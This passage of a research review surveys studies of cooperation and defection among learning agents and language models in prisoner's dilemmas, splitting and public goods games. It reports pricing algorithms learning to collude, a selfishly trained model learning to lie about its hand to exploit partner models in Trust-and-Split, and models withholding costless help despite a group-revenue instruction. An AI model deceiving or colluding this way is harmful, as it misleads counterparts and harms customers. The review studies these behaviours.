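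*Artificial intelligence, algorithmic pricing, and collusion* (Calvano and colleagues, 2020) showed that Q-learning algorithms can learn to collude. According to Bertrand and colleagues, the algorithms kept prices high by rewarding and punishing each other. Bertrand and colleagues also cite a study of German petrol stations, where machine-learning pricing tools spread after 2017. The tools raised profit margins only where several competitors used them, which is consistent with collusion but doesn't prove that the algorithms were retaliating.

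Learners without memory can end up charging high prices, but they can't punish a competitor for cutting its price. Bertrand and colleagues regard cooperation sustained by retaliation as stronger and more strategic, because a firm can't profit by breaking away from it.

From an antitrust standpoint, sellers that defect are behaving well, because they compete instead of colluding. The rate of cooperation in an experiment therefore measures only how the players treat each other. Sharing rewards wouldn't prevent collusion, since two sellers that each received half of their joint profit would have even less reason to compete. Preventing it would require a reward that counts the customers' losses or an outside rule against collusion.

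### A built-in motive to reciprocate

In both LOLA and the mixed pool, agents receive only their individual reward. Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, use ordinary learning algorithms but give agents an extra reward for responding in kind to good and bad treatment. It is debatable whether these agents, which they call Reciprocators, cooperate because of how they learn or because their reward has changed.

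A Reciprocator estimates how much each of its partner's actions raised or lowered its own expected return, compared with what the partner would have done on average. It does the same for its own effect on the partner. The running difference between the two is a balance, $B$, which is positive when the partner has helped the Reciprocator more than it has helped the partner. At each step it receives the extra reward

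$$r^{\text{recip}}_t = B_{t-1} \times I_t$$

where $I_t$ is the effect of its current action on the partner's expected return. If the balance is 2 and the action helps the partner by 1.5, the extra reward is 3. If the balance is −2, it gets the same 3 points for harming the partner by 1.5.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two independent learners averaged −1.98 per round against each other. When a Reciprocator replaced one of them, it averaged −1.03 and the remaining independent learner averaged −1.06. Two Reciprocators also cooperated in the coin game, where they earned about 8 points per 32 steps, compared with about 2 for LOLA agents that had to infer each other's policies.

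Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that giving both players the extra reward could be seen as turning the dilemma into a cooperative game. They reply that it encourages agents to influence their partners and doesn't reward cooperation itself. That is true, since it also rewards revenge. But individual reward counts only an agent's own results. The Reciprocator's reward also includes the agent's effect on someone else, so by that definition it has changed. LOLA's hasn't, because its extra term concerns only the agent's own future return. The same test applies to later learning-aware methods such as Advantage Alignment, which researchers have since tried on a language model.

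The Reciprocators' behaviour suggests that they needed the extra reward to keep cooperating. In one experiment, an independent learner became so predictable that its measured influence shrank towards zero, and the Reciprocator's extra reward shrank with it. The Reciprocator then began to exploit the independent learner, which responded by defecting more. The extra reward grew again, and the Reciprocator went back to cooperating.

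The independent learner had the same selfish reward and learning rule whether it played a Reciprocator or another independent learner, but it cooperated only with the Reciprocator. A designer can therefore change how one agent behaves by changing only its co-player's reward.

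## One language model trained under different rewards and learning methods

The experiments on reward and those on learning method mostly used different games and agents, so we can't directly compare the two effects. Nearly all of them also trained small networks from scratch, whereas language models have already learned habits from human text, and many cooperate before anyone trains them on a game.

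Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) ran the closest thing to a controlled test in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. They trained language models on three two-player games, changing either the reward or the learning method while keeping the model and the game the same.

### The three games

The first game is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The game probably appears in the models' training data, so the prompt doesn't name it and calls the two moves A and B. A lone defector gets 5 points instead of the 4 in Leibo and colleagues' version, and the other payoffs are the same. Grim trigger can sustain cooperation at any discount factor above 0.5, and the discount factor here is 0.9, so a patient selfish player has good reason to cooperate with a partner that retaliates. Each game lasts ten rounds. A known last round could in principle lead players to defect in every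 round, but Piche and colleagues found no difference when they made the length random.

In Split No-Comm, two players divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each player sees both players' values for the items and claims some number of each. If their claims for an item exceed the supply, they split it in proportion to their claims. They do best over many rounds if each item goes to whoever values it more. But claiming more never gets a player less in the current round, so each is tempted to claim everything.

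Trust-and-Split adds conversation and private information. Two players divide ten coins, and each receives a secret hand of rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends one message, and then both claim coins at the same time. Both hands and both claims become public before the next round, so a player can discover a lie and retaliate.

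Under the rules of Trust-and-Split, the temptation to defect is small. Suppose a cooperator claims all ten coins with the winning hand and none with the losing hand, while a defector always claims ten. Two cooperators average 50 points per round, because each gets 100 in half the rounds. Two defectors split the coins every time and average 27.5. A defector facing a cooperator averages 52.5 and leaves the cooperator with 25. Defecting therefore raises a player's average by only 2.5 points per round and lowers its partner's by 25, so if agents still end up defecting, a strong temptation can't be the reason.

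### Ordinary training on individual reward

Piche and colleagues had the same model play both sides, under the names Alice and Bob. They ran the games in groups, and every game in a group had the same random events, such as the hands dealt or the item values. To calculate the advantage of a turn, they added up the player's own discounted points from that turn on, leaving out the other player's, and subtracted the average for the other games in the group. Training made the model more likely to repeat what it wrote on turns with a positive advantage and less likely to repeat what it wrote on turns with a negative one.

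With this training, Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 4 to 8 billion parameters all ended up playing greedily in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model began by scoring more than mutual defection yields, but lost that advantage as training went on. The Qwen models also did better than greedy play at first in the two splitting games, then fell back.

In Split No-Comm, the trained models claimed as much as possible of every item, including items they hardly valued. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other the truth about their hands and then both claimed all the coins.

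The prompt for Split No-Comm tells each player to maximise its own total points, so the models had a selfish instruction from the start. That instruction didn't change during training, so it can't explain why the models became greedier.

### Summed reward

Piche and colleagues then trained the model on the sum of both players' points and changed nothing else about the algorithm. The table compares the results in Trust-and-Split with the averages calculated above.

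| Pairing | Calculated points per round | Measured points per round |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents trained on summed reward | 50 each | 49.9 each |
| Two agents trained on individual reward | 27.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Summed reward against individual reward | 25 and 52.5 | 17.5 and 50.6 |

Changing whose points counted was enough to move the same model's results from those calculated for pure defection to almost exactly those calculated for full cooperation. But the cooperators scored very poorly against defectors. They got less than the 25 points they would have had by claiming every coin when they held the winning hand, so they probably gave away some coins that were worth more to them than to their partner.

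Summed reward gives an agent little reason to retaliate, even if it identifies its partner as a persistent defector. Against a player who always defects in this prisoner's dilemma, cooperating makes the total 5 points and defecting makes it 2. An agent maximizing the total should keep cooperating and let its partner take everything, unless retaliation would change what the partner does later. The cooperators may also have failed to retaliate because they had trained only with copies of themselves and had never met a persistent defector.

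Other experiments support this. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, trained small networks on a similar splitting game. Networks trained on summed reward did well with each other but never learned to retaliate against selfishly trained networks, which exploited them. Garcia Segura and colleagues found that giving summed payoffs to the model that influences its partner's learning moved the equilibrium to one where that model cooperates and its partner defects.

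Summed reward solves the problem when one designer trains every agent, but it creates a new problem when agents have different owners. Reward exchange would reduce that problem by making a defector hand over part of its gains, but only if the defector's owner agreed.

### How Advantage Alignment works

Piche and colleagues wanted agents that cooperate without being easy to exploit, so they adapted Advantage Alignment, the method Duque and colleagues had developed for small networks. Like LOLA, it trains an agent to influence what the other agent does. But LOLA is impractical for language models because its calculations grow with the square of the number of parameters.

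Ordinary training adjusts the probability of an action by its advantage. Advantage Alignment replaces the first agent's advantage at turn $t$, written $A^1_t$, with

$$A^1_t + \beta\gamma\,A^2_t\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k$$

- $A^1_t$ is how much better than expected the first agent does from this turn on. By itself, it gives ordinary selfish training.
- $A^2_t$ is the same quantity for the partner. It is positive if the partner does better than expected after this turn.
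- The sum adds up the first agent's own advantages on earlier turns, with recent turns counting more. It is positive if things have gone well for that agent so far, for example because its partner cooperated.
- $\beta$ sets how much the added term matters, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor.

When things have gone well for an agent, the added term makes it more likely to help its partner and less likely to harm it, and the term has the opposite effect when things have gone badly.

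For example, the settings for the prisoner's dilemma are $\beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. If cooperating now has an advantage of −0.5 for the agent and 2 for its partner, and the sum over earlier turns is 2, the added term is 0.5 × 0.9 × 2 × 2 = 1.8. The total is then −0.5 + 1.8 = 1.3, so the agent becomes more likely to cooperate in that situation. If the sum is −2 instead, the total is −2.3, and the agent becomes less likely to cooperate.

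Duque and colleagues derive the formula from self-interest, although it resembles a rule for returning favours. They assume that the partner tends to choose actions that are worth more to it. When the partner does something that benefits the agent, the agent therefore gains if that action becomes worth more to the partner, because the partner is then more likely to repeat it. The agent can increase the action's worth by treating the partner well on later turns, since that worth includes what happens afterwards.

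### What the trained agents did

In the prisoner's dilemma, Advantage Alignment agents averaged 2.96 out of a possible 3 points per round when playing each other, and their strategy was close to tit for tat. When Piche and colleagues set $\beta$ to zero, which removes the term Advantage Alignment adds, the score fell to 1.0, the payoff for mutual defection.

This check matters because Advantage Alignment training differed from ordinary training in a second way. The agents played half of their games against earlier versions of themselves instead of the current one. They still did this with $\beta$ at zero, and it wasn't enough to produce cooperation. Weis and colleagues did get cooperation just by mixing the training partners, but their pool contained random strategies that behaved very differently from one another. An agent's past versions may be too similar to have the same effect.

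The agents also resisted exploitation. Against a player who always defects, they lost the first round of the prisoner's dilemma and then defected too, which lowers their score by about 0.1 points per round over ten rounds. In Trust-and-Split, they cooperated with each other and with the agents trained on summed reward, but almost always defected against defectors. In Split No-Comm, they earned about 86% of what full cooperation would give.

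More surprisingly, they also cooperated with players who always cooperate, even though a purely selfish player should defect to get 5 points per round instead of 3. The simplest explanation is that the agents had learned tit for tat, which never defects first, and had little practice against partners who tolerate defection. By contrast, LOLA agents and the other learning-aware agents described earlier took advantage of partners they could influence.

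These results have several weaknesses. Two of the eight training runs in Trust-and-Split ended in constant defection, and some runs failed in the other games too. Piche and colleagues trace the failures to a drift between the probabilities used in training and those the model used in play. The model's language then deteriorated, and it often broke the required answer format. The researchers also chose $\beta$ separately for each game, taking the smallest value that reliably moved the agents away from greedy play.

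All three games have only two players, and it is harder to retaliate against a specific player in a larger group. Duque and colleagues tested small networks in a seven-player apple game, with five copies of the trained agent and two greedy agents. Their best agent did better than one trained on summed reward, but that agent came from the best of ten runs.

### A new learner with a different partner

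Piche and colleagues next took a fresh model, trained it selfishly by the ordinary method, and changed only its partner, whose policy stayed fixed.

When the partner was GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, the learner began to exploit it in Trust-and-Split after about 150 training steps. The learner sometimes misstated which hand beats which, claimed to hold the winning one, and proposed a split in its own favour, which GPT-5 nano accepted. This experiment was run only once because of its cost, but GPT-OSS-120B, an open model many times larger than the learner, was fooled by the same trick. GPT-OSS-120B was running at low reasoning effort, and its reasoning dealt with arithmetic rather than whether the other player might be lying.

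The learner came to cooperate when its partner was an Advantage Alignment agent, even though its reward and learning method were unchanged and included no term encouraging it to return favours. It cooperated because defecting against that partner didn't earn it more reward. Piche and colleagues used only the six agents from successful training runs, so the result shows how learners respond to a good reciprocator, not how reliably training produces one.

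### Whether Advantage Alignment changes the reward

The added term includes the partner's advantage, which a designer can calculate only from the partner's points. If adding this term amounts to creating a new reward, the prisoner's dilemma result supports the view that reward design causes defection, rather than the view that the learning method does.

Some evidence supports this reading. In the seven-player game, Duque and colleagues found that $\beta$ worked rather like a weight on other agents' welfare. At 0.5, most runs produced agents that ate apples as fast as they could. At 1, the agents guarded their own bushes and ate with moderate restraint. At 2, they left some apples on every bush and the group did best, but greedy agents could exploit them. Piche and colleagues also report that if $\beta$ is too large, agents can increase the added term by doing badly themselves, because two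 negative advantages multiply to a positive number. An agent trying only to increase its own points would have no reason to do that.

I think the better argument is on the other side, at least for moderate values of $\beta$. Duque and colleagues prove that the added term is zero at any Nash equilibrium. If both agents always defect, the term does not push them towards cooperation, and if they have settled on tit for tat, it does not push them away from it. Summed reward, by contrast, changes which outcomes are equilibria, and mutual defection is no longer one in a single round of this prisoner's dilemma. Advantage Alignment keeps the equilibria of the selfish game and affects which of them the agents reach. However, the proof assumes exact advantages, and real training has only noisy estimates.

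The Reciprocators' extra reward was a product similar to the term in Advantage Alignment. Because it was a reward, it also counted towards the value of earlier actions, so an agent could learn to seek out situations where it would collect more of it. The Advantage Alignment term adjusts only the action taken on that turn. Advantage Alignment agents therefore learn in an unusual way from an unchanged reward, whereas the Reciprocators' reward was itself changed.

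### What each side can claim

In Trust-and-Split, summing the points took the same model from 27.5 to 49.9, which supports the view that defection comes from the reward. But individual reward is not enough to produce defection, because the new learner cooperated under individual reward and ordinary training. This is true even if Advantage Alignment counts as a changed reward.

That learner is therefore the best evidence for those who emphasise learning method and co-players, because it doesn't depend on how we classify the added term. But someone had to train its partner to reciprocate, and a population of ordinary selfish learners didn't produce such a partner on its own.

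These results also give some support to the case for cold strategies. Ordinary reward training removed cooperative habits the models started with, which is what Byrnes expects when a system keeps learning from results. It also taught a model to mislead its partner, though nobody had asked for deception. But nobody varied capability while keeping the rest of the training fixed, so the results don't show that a more capable model would have become greedier. The greedy models also served their own interests poorly, ending up with 1 point per round in the prisoner's dilemma while the reciprocators got almost 3.

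## Whether more capable players defect more when payoffs stay the same

Piche and colleagues varied a language model's reward and learning method, but not its capability. Other researchers give different models the same game with the same points, or make one model reason for longer, and compare how often the players cooperate. This tests the capability claim more directly than the network-size comparison in Gathering and Wolfpack, where players also had to learn to aim or to hunt.

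A selfish player does best by defecting in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, but usually does better by cooperating when the game has no known end and its partner reciprocates. So if better reasoners cooperate less in one-shot games, they may just be better at finding the selfish answer. If they also cooperate less in open-ended repeated games, where mutual defection lowers everyone's score, skill is a much less plausible explanation.

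### One-shot games

Li and Shirado had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that normally answers without reasoning first, play a public goods game. Each of four players has 100 points and either keeps them all or puts them all into a pool. The game doubles the pool and splits it equally, so a player who contributes gets only 50 points back from that contribution, and the other three get 50 each.

GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered in a single step. When the prompt asked for five or six steps of reasoning, the rate fell by about 60%. Adding more steps made little further difference, and at 15 steps the rate was 33%. Asking the model to review its first answer had a similar effect to asking for more steps. The model had the same training in every condition, so the change must have come from the prompts and the reasoning they produced.

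Li and Shirado then compared five pairs of models, running each model 100 times per game. The table shows how often they cooperated.

| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |
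| Qwen3-30B → with extended thinking | 100% → 0% | 64% → 0% |

Cooperation was lower with reasoning in every pair, though DeepSeek-V3 hardly ever cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma even without it. The Claude and Qwen rows each show one model with its thinking mode off and on. In the same games with the same points, thinking eliminated Qwen's cooperation but barely affected Claude's, so reasoning does not always remove cooperation.

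In the dictator game, the model divides 100 points between itself and a partner who has no say. This game is better evidence of coldness because the model doesn't have to predict what its partner will do. Qwen gave away an average of 50 points with thinking off and about 10 with it on, and the other four reasoning models also gave less than their non-reasoning counterparts.

Selfishness doesn't explain all the results. In another game, the model sees one player take points from another and can give up some of its own points to punish the taker. A player that cares only about its own points has no reason to do this in a single round. Yet DeepSeek-R1, which never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, punished the taker in all 100 trials. Li and Shirado also didn't tell the models whether more rounds would follow, so the models could have made any of these choices expecting a longer game.

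In some newer models, the difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models has disappeared. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four one-shot dilemmas. All six defected throughout, regardless of their size or whether they used reasoning.

Tewolde and colleagues also tried versions of the games in which cooperating could benefit a selfish player. Players could meet repeatedly, see a new partner's record, hand their choice to a mediator, or sign contracts that moved points between them depending on what each did. Contracts and mediators were the most effective at getting capable models to cooperate, and the models mostly justified their choices by self-interest, as skilled selfish players should. But the researchers had given the models selfish goals, so the results show that they can find the selfish answer but don't show that they would look for it unasked.

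### Repeated games

Evidence from people suggests that intelligence helps cooperation when players meet again. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019), Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos formed groups that differed in intelligence but were otherwise similar, and had them play repeated games. The more intelligent groups cooperated more in the long run. The effect was strong when players had to weigh a gain now against losses later, where foresight should matter most. Agreeableness also raised cooperation, but only temporarily.

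Early reasoning models didn't follow this pattern. Li and Shirado had groups of four models play the public goods game for ten rounds, with each model seeing all earlier choices. Each contribution adds 100 points to the group's total, so a group can gain at most 4,000. On average, four copies of GPT-4o gained 3,932 points and four copies of o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, gained 740.

In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o in the early rounds by free-riding on its contributions. GPT-4o then began to contribute less, and groups with more copies of o1 earned less in total. Although o1 was good at outearning its partners, it was bad at building the kind of group in which it would have earned the most.

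*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a more complicated public goods game, in which seven copies of a model play 15 rounds. Each player gets 20 tokens a round and chooses how many to contribute. The game multiplies contributions by 1.6 and splits them equally among the seven players, so a player gets back about 0.23 tokens for each one it contributes.

Before contributing, players choose between two groups. In one group, they can spend tokens from a separate allowance to reward or punish each other. A reward costs 1 token and gives the other player 1, while a punishment costs 1 and takes away 3. If everyone contributes everything and nobody spends the allowance, each player ends the round with 52 tokens. If everyone free-rides, each ends with 40.

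| Model | Average contribution (out of 20) | Free riders | Tokens earned per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
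| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |

The first four models, which have no built-in reasoning, all contributed more than the reasoning models. A free rider here is a player that contributes 5 tokens or fewer. o1-mini sometimes gave the openly selfish reason that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. But its groups earned slightly less than the 40 tokens they could have had if every player had contributed nothing and left the allowance unspent.

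The three o3-mini rows complicate the claim that reasoning causes free-riding. The model was tested at three levels of reasoning effort, and its contributions rose with effort. At medium effort it never free-rode, but it contributed about half its tokens whatever the others did. The high-effort result deserves little weight because it comes from a single run in which contributions swung widely. Even without that run, o3-mini contributed more at medium effort than at low effort, whereas GPT-4o contributed less when prompted to reason.

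Some models may cooperate without taking future rounds into account. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compares play with a fixed partner and play with changing partners. People cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% with changing ones, as we would expect if they cared about retaliation or future rewards. A Gemma model dropped only from 93% to 88%, a Qwen model cooperated in every round of both versions, and a Phi model cooperated more with changing partners. If a model cooperates regardless of whether it will meet its partner again, better reasoning could easily make it cooperate less when defecting would earn it a higher total reward.

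### Memory and model size

*The Memory Curse* reports that in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game, models cooperated less when shown more past rounds. The prompts instructed models to aim for long-term reward and put the chance of another round at 99%, so patient players had good reason to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, cooperated 92% of the time when shown two past rounds and 21% when shown 80.

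The researchers checked whether long prompts were just confusing the models. They kept 80 rounds in the prompt of a trust game but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation largely recovered, so the models were reacting to the content of the history rather than the length of the prompt. One defection can lead to another, and a long history keeps both in the prompt for many rounds.

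Written reasoning often made the loss of cooperation worse. In the game where reasoning reduced its cooperation most, Llama-3.3-70B, given 80 rounds of history, cooperated 100% of the time when it gave only its decision but 6.9% when it reasoned first. The researchers suggest that models spent much of their reasoning listing past defections, which made retaliation easier to justify. In the public goods game, however, Llama-3.3-70B kept cooperating even when it reasoned first.

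The experiment also allows a comparison by size, because it includes both GPT-OSS-20B and the larger GPT-OSS-120B. Each cell below gives the smaller model's cooperation rate, then the larger one's. In the traveler's dilemma, players earn the most together by making high claims, but each can gain by claiming slightly less than the other. In the trust game, one player invests and the other decides whether to share the returns.

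| Game | No past rounds visible | Two rounds | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 47%, 42% | 92%, 100% | 23%, 100% |
| Public goods game | 4%, 0% | 44%, 75% | 20%, 23% |
| Traveler's dilemma | 21%, 2% | 42%, 93% | 5%, 100% |
| Trust game | 3%, 3% | 29%, 93% | 9%, 58% |

When the models couldn't see past rounds, and so couldn't reciprocate, the larger one usually defected slightly more. When they could see past rounds, the larger one cooperated more in every game. This is expected if capability helps selfish players see when cooperation benefits them, and it is hard to reconcile with a general tendency for more capable players to defect. But with 80 rounds visible, the larger model cooperated only 4% of the time in the public goods game and 13% in the traveler's dilemma, so its lead in cooperation didn't last in every game. These results also come from only one pair of models.

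### Developers and generations

If capability had a strong effect of its own, it should show up across many models. Felipe Affonso's *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* is the widest comparison, with 25 models from seven developers, 38 games and 51,906 trials. Ten of the games measured cooperation. The prompts stated the number of rounds in advance, usually ten, so a selfish player reasoning back from the last round would defect throughout a prisoner's dilemma.

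The models were fairly similar in how well they coordinated and how many steps ahead they reasoned, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso found that a model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size, reasoning ability or generation did.

Newer models didn't all move in the same direction:

| OpenAI's Mini models | Cooperation | Google's Flash models | Cooperation |
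|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.3% | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 38.5% | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% | Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% |

Affonso describes a 33-fold fall for OpenAI's models, but that compares GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Nano, a model in a smaller class. The fall between the Mini models is eightfold, which is still very large. Google's models showed an almost sevenfold rise over the same kind of upgrade, so general progress can't explain both trends.

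Larger models seemed to cooperate more within some families. Anthropic's small Haiku models cooperated about 40% of the time and its larger Sonnet and Opus models about 70%. GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, far more than GPT-5 Mini. These comparisons are much weaker evidence than the ones between generations, because the small and large models faced different opponents. Sixteen mostly small models played each other and fixed strategies such as tit for tat, with five trials per pairing. The nine frontier models played only fixed strategies, once each.

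How often a reciprocating player cooperates depends heavily on its opponents. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after a partner had cooperated and 4.5% after a partner had defected. At those rates, it would cooperate about 75% of the time with partners who cooperate in four rounds out of five, but about 22% of the time with partners who cooperate in one. A smaller Claude with the same policy could therefore have looked much less cooperative just because it played against GPT-5 Nano.

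The averages also don't show when models stop cooperating. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine but never in round ten, the last round, when nobody could retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in that round. Some of the rise in cooperation among Google's models could therefore come from better judgment about when defection is safe, which we would also expect from a capable agent that cares only about its own payoff.

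*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (De Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared older language models (Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) with newer ones (Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2) in a 20-round prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. The newer models were no less cooperative overall. They cooperated between 52% and 57% of the time, while the older ones ranged from 43% for GPT-4o to 57% for Claude 3.5.

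The newer models responded more closely to their partners than the older ones did. They cooperated 91% of the time with a generous partner and 18% of the time with an extortionate one. This looks like better reciprocity rather than more greed.

De Melo and colleagues also ran a harmony game, where cooperating earns a player more whatever the other does. A selfish player has no reason to defect in this game, or in Yadav and colleagues' game, where helping is free. The older models cooperated only about 60% of the time, while the newer ones always did. The older models therefore often lowered their own payoffs, sometimes to match a partner's defection, so we should be cautious about calling their defection selfish or their cooperation kind.

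In the last round against generous partners, GPT-5.2 always defected and Claude 4.6 always cooperated. Both models understood the harmony game perfectly, so it is unlikely that only one of them could see that defecting in the last round would earn more. Last-round behaviour evidently also depends on the set-up, since Gemini 3 always cooperated then if its partner was generous and had a good reputation, but in Affonso's study Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated in the last round.

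A developer's name also doesn't reliably predict how its models will play. In the contribution game of *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), cooperation rates without managers or communication were 100% for Claude, 16% for Grok and 0% for Qwen. But a Qwen model cooperated in every round of the experiment with fixed and changing partners.

### Training or skill

The developer of a reasoning model has usually trained it further than the older model, often on tasks that reward correct answers, and may also have changed the data, the size and the safety training. Any of these differences could explain why o1 defects more than GPT-4o. Li and Shirado assume that paired models share most of their training and treat reasoning as the main difference, but De Melo and colleagues list this confound first among their study's limitations.

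The further training could reduce cooperation even if it doesn't make a model more intelligent or less concerned about others. Li and Shirado point out that many reasoning benchmarks resemble exams or competitions. A model trained on such tasks might treat a social dilemma as another problem with a correct answer, and the textbook answer to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is to defect.

*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) separated the effects of training from those of model size by comparing models at successive stages of training. It tested three versions of each of seven open model families, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters: a base model trained only to predict text, a version trained on demonstrations of good answers, and a version trained further on preferences or rewards. Copies of each model played each other for 200 rounds, with up to 40 past rounds visible.

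In one of the games, each of three players can give up part of their own payoff to benefit the other two. The table shows average cooperation when the total benefit to the others was 2.4 times what the player gave up and when it was only 1.1 times.

| Training stage | Benefit 2.4 × cost | Benefit 1.1 × cost |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 54% | 54% |
| Trained on demonstrations | 16% | 13% |
| Trained further on preferences or rewards | 12% | 9% |

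Most of the fall came with the demonstrations, before any training on preferences or rewards. The number of parameters stayed the same, so size can't explain it. The fall wasn't rational self-interest either. If the benefit is $k$ times the cost $c$, a player who defects against two grim-trigger partners saves $c$ once and then loses $(k-1)c$ in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good when

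$$\frac{\gamma (k-1)c}{1-\gamma} \ge c, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \gamma \ge \frac{1}{k}$$

This gives a threshold of 0.42 for the larger benefit and 0.91 for the smaller one. The prompts gave a 99% chance of another round, so patient players could have sustained cooperation in both cases. The trained models failed to do so and earned fewer points than the base models as a result.

But the base models weren't necessarily more inclined to cooperate. A model that picks one of two options 54% of the time, whatever the payoffs, could be mostly guessing. Guessing can't be the whole explanation, though, because the base models did respond to costs in some of the other games. The demonstrations probably improved the models' understanding of the game as well as changing how they tended to play it. The comparison rules out size as the cause but doesn't fully separate skill from disposition.

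Training also made cooperation fall more when models saw a longer history. When Liu and colleagues extended the visible history from two rounds to 40, average cooperation across six games fell by 1 percentage point in base models, 8 points after training on demonstrations and 11 points after the further training. In one model family, however, an extra stage of reinforcement learning on following instructions raised cooperation in both one-shot and repeated games.

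A fine-tuning experiment in *The Memory Curse* is the clearest sign that cooperation can change without much change in ability. The researchers trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 past rounds visible, its cooperation rose from 50% to almost 100% in that game and from 35% to 100% in the trust game, which wasn't in the training data. Its score on a mathematics benchmark improved by only 2.3%, and its knowledge and coding scores stayed about the same.

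Because 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation, the model may have learned to cooperate rather than to think further ahead. Either way, two models of nearly equal ability can cooperate at very different rates, so a similar difference between a reasoning model and its predecessor need not come from skill.

Tests that change only how much one model reasons avoid most of this problem, but their results differ. Reasoning sharply reduced cooperation in GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, and in Llama-3.3-70B when it was given a long history. It made little difference to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In Affonso's repeated games, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39% to 40% of the time whether thinking was on or off, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate went from 28.5% to 26.5%. So reasoning changes cooperation in some models, but how much depends on what the model had already learned.

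The newest models in these studies are Claude 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and developers have since released more capable ones. Cooperation rates changed by more than 40 percentage points within three generations of both OpenAI's and Google's models, but in opposite directions, so we can't use greater ability alone to predict how the newer models will play.

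## What counts as the reward of a language model

In Gathering, apples were both the points of the game and the signal that changed the agents' networks. A language model that plays from a prompt receives the points only as text, and the game doesn't change its parameters. If it defects, we can't say that a selfish reward made it selfish until we specify which reward we mean.

Three things could count as a language model's reward. The first is the set of signals developers used to train it, such as how accurately it predicted human text and how highly human raters or automatic checkers scored its output. The second is an objective stated in the prompt, such as maximising a group's revenue. The third is the game's payoffs, which the prompt can describe without telling the model to pursue them.

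A model's points in the game, the goal in its prompt and the reward used in its training can favour different moves. Suppose a prompt describes the standard prisoner's dilemma and tells the model to maximise both players' total. Cooperating always adds 2 points to the total, so a model that defects is disobeying its instructions, though it earns 1 more point for itself. If the prompt had told it to maximise its own points, defecting would have followed the instructions. And if its developers had trained it on exam questions where defection is the textbook answer, it might defect under either prompt.

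Researchers who test commercial models know the prompt and the payoffs but usually not the training signals. Piche and colleagues avoided this problem by training a model on the game's points, so the reward explanation applies to their model much as it does to the Gathering agents. For other language models, the most useful experiments are those in which the possible rewards favour different behaviour.

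### Free help that some models withheld

Yadav and colleagues built a game where the stated objective favours helping and the payoffs don't penalise it. Ten copies of one model work for an imaginary company for 20 rounds. Together they hold 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget, and a public directory lists who holds what. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four specific pieces. On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks as often as it likes. It keeps a copy of anything it sends. A finished task earns $10,000 for the agent that submits it.

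The prompt includes an instruction to cooperate and the sentence "Your goal is maximizing the system's overall revenue." But it also includes a revenue board showing each agent's earnings. Sending a piece to an agent that needs it helps the group and leaves the sender's earnings unchanged, so an obedient agent should always send. A selfish agent has no direct reason to send or withhold, though it might hold pieces back to trade for ones it needs. An agent trying to earn more than the others would also have a reason to withhold.

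The researchers wrote a simple program to find the best possible result. It requests everything it needs, sends everything others request, and submits every task as soon as it can. A task takes two rounds, one to collect the pieces and one to submit, so ten agents with two tasks each should finish about 200 tasks in 20 rounds, and the program averaged 204.

Yadav and colleagues then tested eight models, with five runs each. They also ran the two automated conditions, in which software either made all the requests or answered them all. The table gives completed tasks as a percentage of the program's result.

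| Model | Normal play | Software makes requests | Software answers requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
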